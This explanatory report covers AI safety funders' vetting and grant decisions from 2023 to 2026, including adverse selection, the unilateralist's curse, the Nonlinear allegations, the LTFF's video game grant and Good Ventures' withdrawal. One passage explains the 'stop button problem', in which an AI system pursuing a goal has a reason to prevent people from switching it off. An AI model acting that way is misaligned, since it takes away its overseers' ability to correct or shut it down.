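The Future of Life Institute promised more internal review of its grants and, where appropriate, external review. It also said it would ask for more information about an applicant's organisation, staff and history before moving a proposal to later stages. It would exempt organisations it already knew well and those that were clearly unobjectionable, such as major universities.

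The change addressed the main fault by moving a thorough check earlier in the process, but it exempted organisations that FLI already knew well. Although the exemption saves time, how well a funder knows an applicant is a matter of opinion, especially when a relative of someone at the funder works with the applicant. FLI also promised nothing specific about how it would word letters of intent or handle applications connected to its leaders' families.

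A funder needs to check people as well as organisations, because an organisation can change its name. The Nya Dagbladet Foundation became the Nordic Independent Media Foundation in December 2023, according to Expo (2025). Andersson remained its president. Someone who searched only for the new name could easily miss the reporting on FLI's offer, while a search for Andersson would find it. Nya Dagbladet also deleted its statement in support of ethnopluralism after Expo and other media wrote about it, so a funder that visited the site later would not see what FLI said had changed its mind, though an archived copy might still show it.

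The newspaper's publishers also run an English-language site, The Nordic Times, which they founded in 2022. Many of its articles are direct translations from Nya Dagbladet, but it does not explain the connection. The site lists Per Andersson as its publisher, and Markus Andersson's full name in the Swedish population register is Per Markus Andersson. International media had cited the site more than 15 times by 2025. An Australian journalist who had used it as a source told Expo that he had recognised its columnists' conservative leanings but not its ties to the Swedish far right.

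These findings lend some support to FLI's complaint that the publishers hid their extremism from foreigners. They also show why it helps to check who owns an outlet, what else its owners publish and what they have previously called themselves.

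## 2023: Private warnings between funders and the dispute over how strictly to screen

In 2023 AI safety funders argued about how much private information about applicants to share and who should collect it. They also disagreed about how many good projects a funder should be willing to lose to stop a harmful one. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could have learned what it needed to know about Nya Dagbladet from the newspaper's own website, but other warnings never appear in public. A former colleague or another funder may know that an applicant faked data or abandoned an earlier project, and have good reasons not to publish it.

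### Adverse selection

In August 2023 Linchuan Zhang, who assessed applications for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), published a warning to new funders and to rich donors who were thinking of choosing their own grants. Zhang welcomed them, partly because applicants may be afraid to criticise funders when there are only one or two. But newcomers faced adverse selection, meaning they tended to be offered projects that better-informed funders had already turned down.

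An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 projects, half of them good, apply to an established fund that judges 80% of projects correctly. It supports 40 good projects and 10 bad ones. A new donor then hears from the other 50, of which only 10 are good. If the donor is just as accurate and makes independent mistakes, it supports 8 good projects and 8 bad ones. Half of the donor's grants are bad, compared with a fifth of the fund's.

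Many rejected projects were seeking funding at the time. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the LTFF had accepted 37.4% of applications since January 2022 and paid 327 grants, which implies more than 500 rejections in 16 months.

Zhang described some of the LTFF's cases, changing details and sometimes merging several into one to protect the applicants. Many of these projects later found other funders.

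Some applications impressed outsiders more than specialists. One academic proposed what looked like a promising new line of safety research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that such work was common there. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from a neglected academic perspective, but someone in that general field thought the applicant's published work lacked rigour. Community members endorsed a third applicant, but after reading the plan closely, the LTFF's managers could not tell how it differed from ordinary work on making AI more capable.

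Other applicants had a poor record that only an earlier funder would know about. One had received a research grant but produced no results, not even negative ones, and never explained why. More often, the LTFF had seen the results of an earlier grant and found them mediocre.

The most serious cases concerned applicants' character. When a colleague mentioned rumours about an applicant, Zhang investigated and found enough to refuse the grant. Zhang's examples of such findings included credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts and harm to colleagues. In another case, a funder that had already rejected the applicant told Zhang of serious doubts about the project leader's competence in a sensitive field.

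In one case, another funder would have delayed or lost a sound project if it had waited for the LTFF. Zhang had minor concerns about the applicant's history and began to look into them, then learned that the other funder had already paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. Zhang followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of the concerns had come true.

Several donors told one of Zhang's colleagues that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would have done so, only more slowly. They had not asked the LTFF, and the colleague found that it had already rejected some of these projects and would probably have rejected others.

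### Why funders keep rejections private

A phone call would have corrected that mistake, but Zhang argued that publishing the reasons for a rejection would often be wrong. Some of the evidence comes from people who spoke in confidence. Writing it up takes time, and a fund that publicly criticises someone with no money or position can look like a bully. Applicants might also stay away if a failed application could damage their reputation.

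A published rejection can also mislead other funders. If the LTFF narrowly decides against a project and publishes that decision, a second funder may treat it as evidence against the project, and a third may be swayed by the two rejections. All three decisions then rest on one uncertain judgement. Zhang wanted to avoid giving such subjective choices too much authority.

When funders keep their assessments private, a new funder can't tell whether others overlooked a project, rejected it for bad reasons or for reasons that don't matter to the new funder, or found a serious problem. The LTFF rejected most unsuccessful applications because it thought the projects were not worth their cost. Figures from Bergal and colleagues also imply that the fund rejected about a quarter of all applications at a first reading. A donor who assumes that a rejected applicant is hiding something will therefore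 usually be wrong.

A co-founder of AI Safety Impact Markets, a platform for publicly posted proposals, thought the field should publish by default, with exceptions where necessary. In the co-founder's experience, most applicants wanted criticism, because funders' rejections rarely came with any. A note that a fund had simply failed to find an expert to assess a project would help the applicant with other donors. Making a rumour public could also allow someone who knew the applicant well to correct it.

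This works better for criticism of plans than for accusations against people. An applicant can revise a weak plan, and the criticism then applies only to the earlier draft. People may go on associating someone with a rumour of misconduct after it has been disproved, and witnesses may refuse to speak if they expect their evidence to be published online. Private exchanges between funders avoid some of these problems, but they depend on somebody asking, and Zhang noted that other funders often did not think to.

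### The unilateralist's curse

Adverse selection explains why a new funder may be offered worse projects. A related argument explains why a harmful project is more likely to be funded when many funders consider it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group of people who all want to do good, any one of whom can carry out a plan alone. Each person estimates the plan's value independently and acts if the estimate is positive. If the plan is in fact harmful, one person who is too optimistic is enough to bring it about, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

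Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The argument adapts the "winner's curse" from auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that a winning bidder may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the only funder willing to back a project should ask why the others declined.

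In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, nobody is selfish or biased, and each person's estimate equals the plan's true value *V* plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful plan for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical error is about as large as the harm. One person then has a 16% chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people, 58% with five, and 82% with ten.

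"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposed a "principle of conformity" for cases where several people can each carry out a plan alone, so the most optimistic may go ahead with a bad one. Each person should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel this effect. Funders could do this by sharing their evidence, accepting a majority vote, or raising their own standards. In one version of the model, where plans are as likely to be good as bad, two people should each act only if their estimate of the plan's value exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. A funder can apply such a standard without talking to anyone if it has a rough idea of how many others are considering the project.

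*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that the unilateralist's curse affects people who take their own estimates at face value and is not a general flaw of collective action. A funder who has already lowered their estimate of a grant's value because other funders declined it does not need to lower it again.

Deferring to other funders can also go too far. The same paper describes the reverse case, in which any one member of a group can block a plan. Suppose four funders are considering a good project and agree to drop it if any of them rejects it. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that they drop it is about 50%. A private warning can have this effect when every funder who hears it treats it as a veto.

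Bostrom and colleagues raised an objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. If Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, he probably would not have leaked them. Bostrom and colleagues answered that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also thought acting alone could have been useful in the past because people were then too deferential for other reasons.

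Others have defended independent action more strongly. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* complains that people tend to cite the idea when they want to stop someone else from acting.

How well the model fits a grant depends on the grant's size and on how independently the funders judge it. One optimistic donor can pay for a $30,000 project, but a laboratory that needs money from several funders has to convince more than one. Funders who went to the same conferences and trust the same advisers make similar mistakes, so ten of them may be no more likely than three or four independent funders to let a harmful project through. They are also more likely to overlook the same good project.

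### The community health team

The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) already collected private warnings within the effective altruism (EA) movement. It handled reports of harassment, dishonesty and other harmful behaviour, and sometimes passed its concerns to organisations, including funders. *The community health team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) describes its methods. Julia Wise had done this work since 2016, and by 2022 the team had five members.

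If the complainant consented, Wise asked the accused for their side. The complainant and the accused often agreed on the basic facts but interpreted them differently. If the complainant did not want the accused to know about the complaint, the team might keep the accused out of CEA's conferences or advise against giving them certain roles, such as organising a local group. It usually did not object to them doing research. Wise accepted that this was unfair to anyone wrongly accused, but thought people would stop reporting problems if she broke their confidence.

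She published anonymised summaries of all 19 such cases from about a year, roughly 2021. Three involved funders, and in two of those the team's inquiries helped the applicant. In one, a funder had heard a vague report of misconduct, which Wise traced to its source and found to be less serious than it sounded. In the other, a member of a proposed project had once lied significantly during a mental health episode and had publicly asked to be held accountable. Wise talked to the person and their manager about how they would handle a relapse, then told the funder that her concerns were resolved. In the third case, the team advised a funder about a grant that might have damaged the funder's reputation.

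In both cases that helped applicants, the team replaced a vague worry with a specific account, which a funder could not easily have done by itself. But both cases depended on the team being able to talk to the people involved.

Commenters disagreed about whether the team was too cautious or too powerful. One thought the team was cautious by default, and that people who complained might leave the movement if they felt nobody had taken them seriously. Wise was sure this had happened, but she also knew people who thought CEA was too quick to exclude others on limited evidence. In 2023 the team announced in *Community Health & Special Projects* that an external investigation was examining its response to reports of sexual misconduct by one man in the movement.

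The team's link to funders made some people afraid to confide in it. A commenter quoted a 2021 email in which Wise wrote that people asked for her impressions of applicants, and that it was hard to keep complaints separate from what funders heard. Wise replied that she would keep specific confidences, such as an addiction, but would probably tell a funder in general terms how suitable she thought someone was. She was not sure she had ever based such advice on what the person had told her. The commenter said that reporting a conflict almost always makes everyone involved look a little bad, so people could not safely report one to somebody who also evaluated them.

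Jaime Sevilla, in *jsevillamol's Shortform*, called the team well intentioned but sometimes "downright incompetent", and wanted its members to give up their advisory positions at EA's funds. He wanted the team to give more warnings about sketchy behaviour, and on less evidence. But he worried about grant-funded organisers of local groups. He knew of at least three situations in which such organisers felt the team was pressing them towards a certain choice, such as not banning someone, and feared losing their funding if they refused. They could not tell whether the team was acting as a boss or a neutral mediator.

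Catherine Low, a member of the team, replied that three of Sevilla's stories seemed to concern a single conflict between two people. She said the team had found no threats of violence, sexual harassment or similarly serious behaviour in that case, and had made a judgement that Sevilla disagreed with. She did not recognise his fourth story.

A manager at EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, said the team rarely commented on grants and was almost always helpful when it did. It typically advised that an applicant should not do community work in person because several people had felt uncomfortable around them. It did not typically advise on whether a group had a good strategy. Another participant in Sevilla's discussion argued that money was one of the movement's few ways to enforce basic decency. This person thought critics blamed the team for not acting strongly enough and then wanted to take away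 what little power it had.

The complaints conflict less than they seem to, because a funder can accept a report of misconduct from the team without asking the team which organisers deserve money. This would not satisfy someone who wants to complain about a funder's employee while applying to that funder, because the team would be advising the organisation they were complaining about.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later clarified some of its rules. Its *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) took effect that August, and Wise, Low and Darnell (2024), in *Contact people for the EA community*, advised people to read it before sharing anything sensitive. According to *What does "community health" mean?* on CEA's website, the community health team may seek an outside opinion when a complaint concerns one of its own major funders. The team still informs other organisations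 about problems, according to CEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### The allegations against Nonlinear

In September 2023, private warnings about Nonlinear, an AI safety organisation, became public. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz had founded it in 2021 to research, fund and start projects that reduce AI risk, and Spartz's brother Drew worked with them. Nonlinear also ran a service that let applicants reach more than 30 AI safety funders with one form.

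*Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023) reported the experiences of two former employees, whom it called Alice and Chloe. Ben Pace had managed a shared office in the Bay Area that Woods and Drew Spartz of Nonlinear applied to visit. The references Woods supplied were positive, but someone else told Pace that former employees felt exploited and were afraid to say so. He let the visit go ahead because he thought anyone could abuse a system that banned people over vague, anonymous accusations. On the first day of the visit, a second person in the office gave him a similar warning.

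Pace then spent between 100 and 200 hours investigating and talked to 10 to 15 people. Alice and Chloe said that they had lived and travelled with the founders for very little pay, without being legally employed and with little contact with anyone else. They described pressure to drive without a licence and to carry illegal drugs across a border, and they feared retaliation if they criticised Nonlinear. Pace concluded that Woods and Emerson Spartz were significantly responsible for the harm and for the employees' silence. He told readers that he had mostly searched for negative information. After publication, he paid the two women $5,000 each.

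Nonlinear said it disputed at least 85 claims in Pace's post. Woods (2023) replied in *Nonlinear's Evidence* that the complaints came mostly from two of 21 employees and that one of them had accused most of her previous employers of abuse. Spartz objected in *Emerson Spartz* that many readers mistook Pace's short summary of Nonlinear's position for its full response. Pace had talked to the founders for about three hours before publishing, and Spartz had called Pace's summary of that conversation good. The posts collected under *Nonlinear (org)* (Zerner, 2023), a short LessWrong reference page, include the blogger TracingWoodgrains's critique of the investigation.

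Some disagreements were about simple facts. Alice said that when she was ill with COVID-19 in Puerto Rico, nobody would fetch her vegan food. Nonlinear said that someone had bought her vegan burgers. Pace trusted Chloe's account more readily because nobody he talked to questioned her honesty, and she described many of the same conditions as Alice.

The warning that started the investigation was partly wrong. According to the warning, Nonlinear had failed to pay people what it had promised. Pace found that the pay was very low, at about $1,000 a month, but that Nonlinear had mostly not broken promises about it. A funder that repeated the warning without checking it would have spread this mistake along with a concern that Pace considered well founded.

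At least three outside funders had supported Nonlinear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended that Jaan Tallinn give it $599,000 for general support through Rethink Charity USA, the third-largest grant on the fund's published list for the first half of 2022. The FTX Future Fund gave $250,000. Open Philanthropy gave $15,000 to help start an agency for hiring personal assistants (*Nonlinear Fund Personal Assistant Hiring Agency*). Emerson Spartz also gave six-figure sums of his own money each year.

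Better vetting is unlikely to have revealed the alleged mistreatment before these decisions. Open Philanthropy made its grant in January 2022, the month Chloe started. Alice left in June and Chloe in July. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was choosing its grants while they still worked there, so calling current staff might have helped. But staff who feared retaliation might not have told a funder much.

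A forum user needed about five minutes to find angry employee reviews of Dose, a company Spartz had run before Nonlinear. Pace pointed out that more than half of the negative reviews were written after Spartz sold the company. However, a 2015 review from his time there accused managers of ordering positive reviews. The reviews would have justified asking how Spartz treated staff, but they were too weak as evidence to reject Nonlinear.

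Under SFF's procedure, one person's enthusiasm could also outweigh other people's doubts. That round had five recommenders, and the fund says its system generally favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about. The recommenders were in a similar position to the five people in the unilateralist's model, except that they discussed the applications and Tallinn could adjust the amounts. Recommenders could also publicly disown a grant. SFF marked one other grant on the list as disowned, but not Nonlinear's.

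The first detailed public warning came in November 2022, ten months before Pace's post. Nonlinear had offered emergency money to groups that lost their FTX grants. An anonymous commenter on the post *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* accused Woods and Emerson Spartz of mistreating employees and interns, while admitting that this was gossip without hard evidence. Woods replied that one former employee had spread most of the accusations, and offered to show bank records to CEA. A current intern and one of Woods's former colleagues defended Nonlinear.

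Another anonymous commenter claimed that at least one grantmaker at a major EA funder had said people had reservations about Nonlinear, but had still suggested a meeting with Woods. The comment doesn't name the funder or explain the reservations. It seems to refer to events around 2021, before Alice and Chloe worked at Nonlinear, so it isn't evidence that any funder knew about the later allegations. A third commenter thought, with modest confidence, that someone had already reported the problems to CEA's community health team.

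None of the three funders appears to have announced a change of course because of the allegations. By September 2023 the Future Fund no longer existed. SFF's and Open Philanthropy's grant pages do not mention any attempt to recover money. The EA Forum's entry on Nonlinear listed no new institutional grants as of December 2023. Funders may have quietly decided not to support Nonlinear again, or Nonlinear may not have applied.

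Mistreatment of staff would not necessarily have given a funder grounds to reclaim a grant, especially one for general support. Pace advised past funders to ask for receipts, because he thought there was a more than 20% chance that Nonlinear would spend a grant on something other than what it had told the funder. He based this on his general impression of the founders and did not identify a grant that Nonlinear had misspent. In November 2022 Nonlinear had said it would not use its Future Fund grant for emergency payments because they were outside the grant's purpose, which is mild evidence that it respected such limits. Asking for receipts was still sensible, because it would have taken little effort and could have shown whether Nonlinear had spent its grants as it told funders it would.

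Funders could not have repeated Pace's investigation for every applicant. Spending 100 hours on each of the LTFF's 327 grants would have taken 32,700 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. But they could have called a former employee who was not on the applicant's list of references, and investigated further if what they heard was worrying.

Commenting on Wise's post after the dispute, the blogger TracingWoodgrains argued that nobody should take serious action against people who had no chance to hear and answer the accusations. The blogger said that courts had developed due process for good reason, and that victims fear retaliation but so do false accusers and people who interpret an ambiguous situation negatively. This is a strong argument against a formal ban or a warning sent to every funder. It is weaker when a single funder declines to make a grant, because nobody is entitled to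 one. But a few funders pay for most AI safety work, so if they all decline after hearing the same story, the result may be much the same as a ban.

### Seed investing and the cost of harmful projects

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, was not sure adverse selection was worth much effort. In reply to Zhang, he compared university admissions with investing in very new companies. A university that admits weak students damages its reputation and its other students' education, so it should try to avoid mistakes. An investor in very new companies can back 99 failures as long as the hundredth is Facebook. Chen thought AI safety grants were more like the investments, which is a version of the case for hits-based giving. He admitted, though, that charities' results are harder to measure than profits and that a record with few bad grants might help with fundraising.

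He also thought the best projects often looked unpromising at first. Manifold, the prediction market company he had helped start, "looked pretty sketchy" when it applied for early funding. The start-up programme Y Combinator and an EA programme in the Bahamas both turned it down, but the blogger Scott Alexander's ACX Grants supported it. SFF later recommended $343,000 for it in the same round as Nonlinear's grant.

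Another commenter objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do far more harm than wasting the money would. For example, a funder might pay for outreach by someone who antagonises the people they are supposed to persuade, or support a researcher who publishes dangerous information.

Chen agreed that this could happen but thought its importance depended on how large and how common the harms were. He described two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 achieve roughly nothing. Funding all of them would achieve +600, which Chen thought would beat trying to pick the ten most promising. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding everything would achieve −1,000.

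Adding a screen to Chen's examples shows how much error a funder can tolerate. Suppose the screen stops 80% of the harmful projects but also rejects some of the best ones. The figures below are illustrative averages and ignore the cost of screening.

| Share of the best projects wrongly rejected | Total value, first example | Total value, second example |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | +600 | −1,000 |
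| 0% | +920 | +1,400 |
| 10% | +820 | +1,200 |
| 32% | +600 | +760 |
| 50% | +420 | +400 |
| 70% | +220 | 0 |
| 100% | −80 | −600 |

In the first example, the screen prevents 320 of the 400 units of harm, so it becomes worse than funding everything if it loses more than 320 of the 1,000 units of benefit, or 32%. In the second, it prevents 2,400 units of harm and the best projects are worth only 2,000 in total, so screening is always better than funding everything. But if the screen rejects more than 70% of the best projects, the funder would do better to make no grants.

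Chen believed that the best projects are much better than the worst are bad, as in his first example. Even if he is right, screening can be worthwhile, depending on what funders check. Requiring a long track record or the approval of established experts could easily exclude more than 32% of the best projects, because founders with unusual ideas often have neither. Checking for plagiarism or faked data should exclude far fewer, since there is little reason to expect the best researchers to have done either.

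The number of funders also matters. Suppose a project applies to four funders and needs only one of them to say yes. If each funder's screen stops 80% of harmful projects and their errors are independent, a harmful project has a 59% chance of getting past at least one screen. If each funder also wrongly rejects 32% of the best projects, the chance that all four reject the same one is only 1%. If all four rely on a single shared screen, a harmful project's chance of getting through falls to 20%, but one of the best projects' chance of being rejected by all four rises to 32%. Funders can avoid much of this trade-off by sharing evidence of misconduct while judging for themselves whether an idea is promising.

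## 2024 to 2026: Grants questioned by outsiders, and support withdrawn for reputation or strategy

Austin Chen's case for tolerating failed grants works only if a few other grants succeed on a very large scale. In 2024, donors began asking the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to show that some of its grants had done so. Critics later asked who was choosing the grantees, and whether the donors' investments in AI companies affected the choice. Meanwhile, the field's largest donor dropped some grantees for reasons of reputation or strategy rather than misuse of its money.

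### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022 the LTFF approved $100,000 for a small company, Lone Pine Games, to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem". The problem is that an AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The game was supposed to explain this to the public and to people working in science and engineering.

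Almost two years later, an EA Forum user browsing the fund's public database searched for the game and found no mention of it outside the fund's own page. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, in 2020, but had since abandoned it and put the source code online. The user doubted that even a finished game would have added much, since the YouTube presenter Rob Miles had already explained the problem clearly in two videos in 2017. The user estimated that the same money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives.

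The reviewer claimed to have found many other cases, some worse. These cases included video makers who had produced almost nothing, people who needed large sums to change careers, and independent researchers who had published no papers. But the reviewer gave no count, so readers could not tell from the post whether the game was typical.

Oliver Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, agreed that the developer did not seem to have done much with the money and that the grant looked bad in retrospect, although a game might still appear. He said he probably would not make the grant again. He pointed out that most new software ventures produce nothing, and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a competent engineer's time at market rates. He also told donors who expected the rigour of GiveWell, which publishes detailed estimates of what global health charities achieve, not to give to the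 LTFF. He thought nobody could offer that kind of analysis for work on the long-term future.

Habryka added that the fund made the grant when money was unusually plentiful, partly because of FTX, and good projects were hard to find. This helps explain the decision but doesn't fully justify it, since the LTFF could have saved the $100,000 for a leaner year, such as 2025.

One of Habryka's colleagues at the fund doubted that games were a good way to teach people about AI risk. *Universal Paperclips*, a well-made game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days, but the colleague knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. Habryka knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Both were relying on people they knew, and a survey of people working in the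 field could have provided more evidence.

Other readers asked whether the fund could get its money back. A manager at EA Funds explained that every grantee signs an agreement and sends a progress report every six months. The agreements often allow the fund to reclaim money for unsatisfactory progress, but the manager was nervous about doing so unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress beforehand. A commenter suggested checking effort instead, since a developer who took the money and barely worked on the game would in effect have spent it on something else. The manager believed that the developer in this case had put in the promised hours.

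The fund had not tied its payments to results. The manager said it would probably do so if it made such a grant again, but that agreeing on the criteria could double the time needed to evaluate an application. A playable prototype halfway through would have been a fairly obvious condition for a $100,000 grant to a company with one earlier game.

### Has anyone counted the successes?

The reviewer wanted a thorough evaluation of seven years of grants. One commenter proposed spending 2% of the LTFF's money on an outside evaluator. Assuming the fund gave $1 million a year, the commenter estimated that this would provide $60,000 to review about three years of grants, enough to pay a competent person for four to six months. The fund was actually giving five or six times as much, so $60,000 would have been closer to 0.4% of three years' grants.

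The same commenter wanted funders to label their long shots in advance, because otherwise a fund can describe a grant as a dependable project if it works and as a long shot if it doesn't. Someone else suggested a cheaper method, in which grantees would report on a form how far they had achieved their original aims, and random audits would keep them honest.

In one modest 2021 study, the researcher Nuño Sempere used public information to look up 23 grants that the LTFF had made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and six had disappointed or failed. He found too little information to judge the other six.

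About two-thirds of the grants Sempere could judge had therefore met expectations, or just under half of all 23 if the six he couldn't trace all failed. A grant can meet expectations without being a hit, and a sample of 23 could easily contain no hits even if the fund's approach was sound. The grants he reviewed also came before the fund's busiest and richest years.

No comparable study of the LTFF's later grants appears to exist. In 2022, another forum user found that EA Funds had raised roughly $50 million without publishing any assessment of its finished grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had not published an assessment of EA Grants either. Habryka said that better public retrospectives would be among his first projects if he had more time. Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 research competition remains one of the few other attempts to assess finished grants.

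### When a second funder's money replaces the first's

A funder can also reduce or end its support when the grantee has done nothing wrong. One such case caused an argument on the EA Forum. An AI safety project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and early 2023 when it received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Open Philanthropy then agreed to cover the lower of the project's two budgets, minus that $200,000.

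The person who first described the case accused Open Philanthropy of cutting a grant it had already promised. Open Philanthropy had not broken a promise, and the accuser corrected the order of events and apologised after hearing from someone involved.

The person from the project was still unhappy. Open Philanthropy could now spend $200,000 on its own priorities, while SFF's grant had given the project no extra money. An Open Philanthropy employee could not identify the case, but agreed that a funder that has agreed to pay generally should not then deduct all of another funder's grant from its own.

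A full deduction is sometimes reasonable. One researcher who had needed salary for a fixed period thought it fair that Open Philanthropy paid only what another grant had not covered. A funder might also believe that a project will do well with $100,000 but grow too fast with $200,000. When Habryka recommended grants for SFF, his rule was to meet the other funder halfway. If one funder thinks a group should have $600,000 and the other thinks $400,000, each pays half of its own figure and the group receives $500,000. That way, neither funder gains much by waiting for the other to go first.

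### Good Ventures leaves some areas

The withdrawal that affected the most people came from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it would not expand into new ones in the near future.

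Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise. He cited research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration as an example of work Good Ventures did not want to take up. Others affected included groups working on wild animals and farmed invertebrates, and parts of the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in better reasoning, many of whom write on LessWrong.

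Moskovitz wrote in comments on the EA Forum that grants took his attention and energy as well as his money, and that people held him responsible for whatever he funded. He wanted his giving to reflect his own values rather than those of the forum's readers. He declined to go through the individual decisions because he expected critics to use each new detail in another attack.

That silence was understandable, but it left grantees unsure why they had lost support. A group can try to improve weak results, but that won't help if the donor is uncomfortable with its associates or the subject it works on.

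Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, was among the grantees that lost funding. Open Philanthropy and SFF had been its two main funders. By Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy could no longer support Lightcone because of Good Ventures' decision. In late 2024 he appealed to the public for about $3 million to keep Lightcone running for another year, while the FTX estate was also claiming money from it. The decision was a small adjustment for Good Ventures, but it threatened Lightcone's existence. Berger himself called the field's dependence on one funder a structural risk.

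Lightcone survived, but other projects may have closed quietly or never started.

### The Manifest conference

Within days of Good Ventures' announcement, the Guardian published an article objecting to several speakers invited to Manifest, a prediction market conference held at Lightcone's venue in Berkeley. These speakers had promoted eugenics or made claims about race and intelligence. One was the writer Richard Hanania, who had contributed to white supremacist websites under a pseudonym in his twenties. He acknowledged this in 2023 and said he no longer held those views.

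The article probably did not cause the withdrawal, because Good Ventures had already notified the grantees it was dropping. But many readers treated both events as part of the same argument about whether a funder should care whom its grantees associate with.

The organisers said they had invited people who were interesting or knew about forecasting, and had not chosen anyone for their views on race. Some attendees replied that the guest list affected who came. They argued that if a few speakers made some people feel unwelcome, those people would stay away the next year. The remaining audience would be more tolerant of such speakers, making similar invitations easier, so the conference could drift towards these speakers even if nobody agreed with them.

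Habryka and others objected to funders policing associations. Moskovitz's foundation had funded Lightcone, which had rented a venue to the organisers, who had invited a speaker with objectionable writings. If grantees were responsible for every such connection, they would have to vet their customers' guests. Habryka also worried that grantees would hide their friendships and opinions from a funder who might punish them, so the funder would know less about the people it supported. Because there were so few other sources of money, one donor's preferences could become a rule for the whole field.

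Moskovitz answered that nobody is entitled to his money. He can reasonably decline to support a group whose public associations embarrass him or make his other grantees' work harder.

It also matters whose conduct the funder objects to. SFF cited John Wentworth's own public statements when it withdrew its recommendation for him in October 2026, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dropped the editors of Nya Dagbladet over articles they had published. A funder can infer much less about a landlord's judgement or values when the landlord's renters invite someone controversial, although a landlord who keeps renting to them is choosing to do so.

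### A census of grantmakers

In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied for AI regulation, argued that AI safety funders lacked ordinary professional skills. He went through the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and SFF. He found six who had worked for non-profits outside effective altruism. One had been a chief development officer for a decade, three had led teams or worked on the front line, and two had briefly held unrelated jobs. None of the staff appeared to have made grants for a conventional foundation.

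Green-Lowe had a personal stake, because all five funders had turned CAIP down and it had just stopped operating for lack of money. He also had the kind of experience he found missing, because he had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services. In those competitions, independent judges scored every application against published criteria, and everyone could see the final scores. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged.

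By comparison, the replies he received from AI safety funders were vague. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, without saying how it had measured them. At the LTFF, one manager scored each application from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved an application if its average score passed a threshold, which had risen to 2.9 from between 2.0 and 2.5. But the managers had no shared list of criteria for assigning scores.

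The census has limits beyond its author's interest in the result. A LinkedIn profile can omit relevant work, and some of SFF's recommenders are anonymous. Green-Lowe counted only people who worked on AI safety, so he left out Carl Robichaud of Longview, who had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a large US foundation. Green-Lowe later mentioned him as someone the AI team should consult. Above all, Green-Lowe recorded where people had worked but did not test whether outside experience leads to better grants.

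Green-Lowe sent a draft to the five funders a week before publishing. Several people suggested corrections, but he thought none of them changed his main point. One LTFF manager told him that no well-functioning fund anywhere had formal criteria. This was wrong, since Green-Lowe could point to several foundations that publish theirs. The manager's better argument was that the LTFF deliberately employed people with different principles.

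Another grantmaker feared that applicants would focus on raising their scores. An advocacy group judged by its number of meetings with Congress could arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the meetings' quality, and could overrule a total score they thought misleading if they wrote down why.

Counting apartments is easier than measuring reductions in existential risk. A fund manager once suggested that funders estimate "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100 of them. The manager later abandoned the idea as too difficult and returned to qualitative guesses. That difficulty is a reason to distrust precise totals, but it doesn't justify keeping the criteria private. Publishing them would at least let applicants see whether a funder had rejected their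 plan, their record or their kind of work.

### Shares in Anthropic

Journalists and political opponents became more interested in the donors' motives. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and culture researcher, had been adding up the field's grants from public databases for years. Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's "AI panic", put the total since 2014 at half a billion dollars, most of it from Open Philanthropy. By November 2025 she had mapped hundreds of organisations and more than $1 billion, according to Fortune (2025). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, used her work to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

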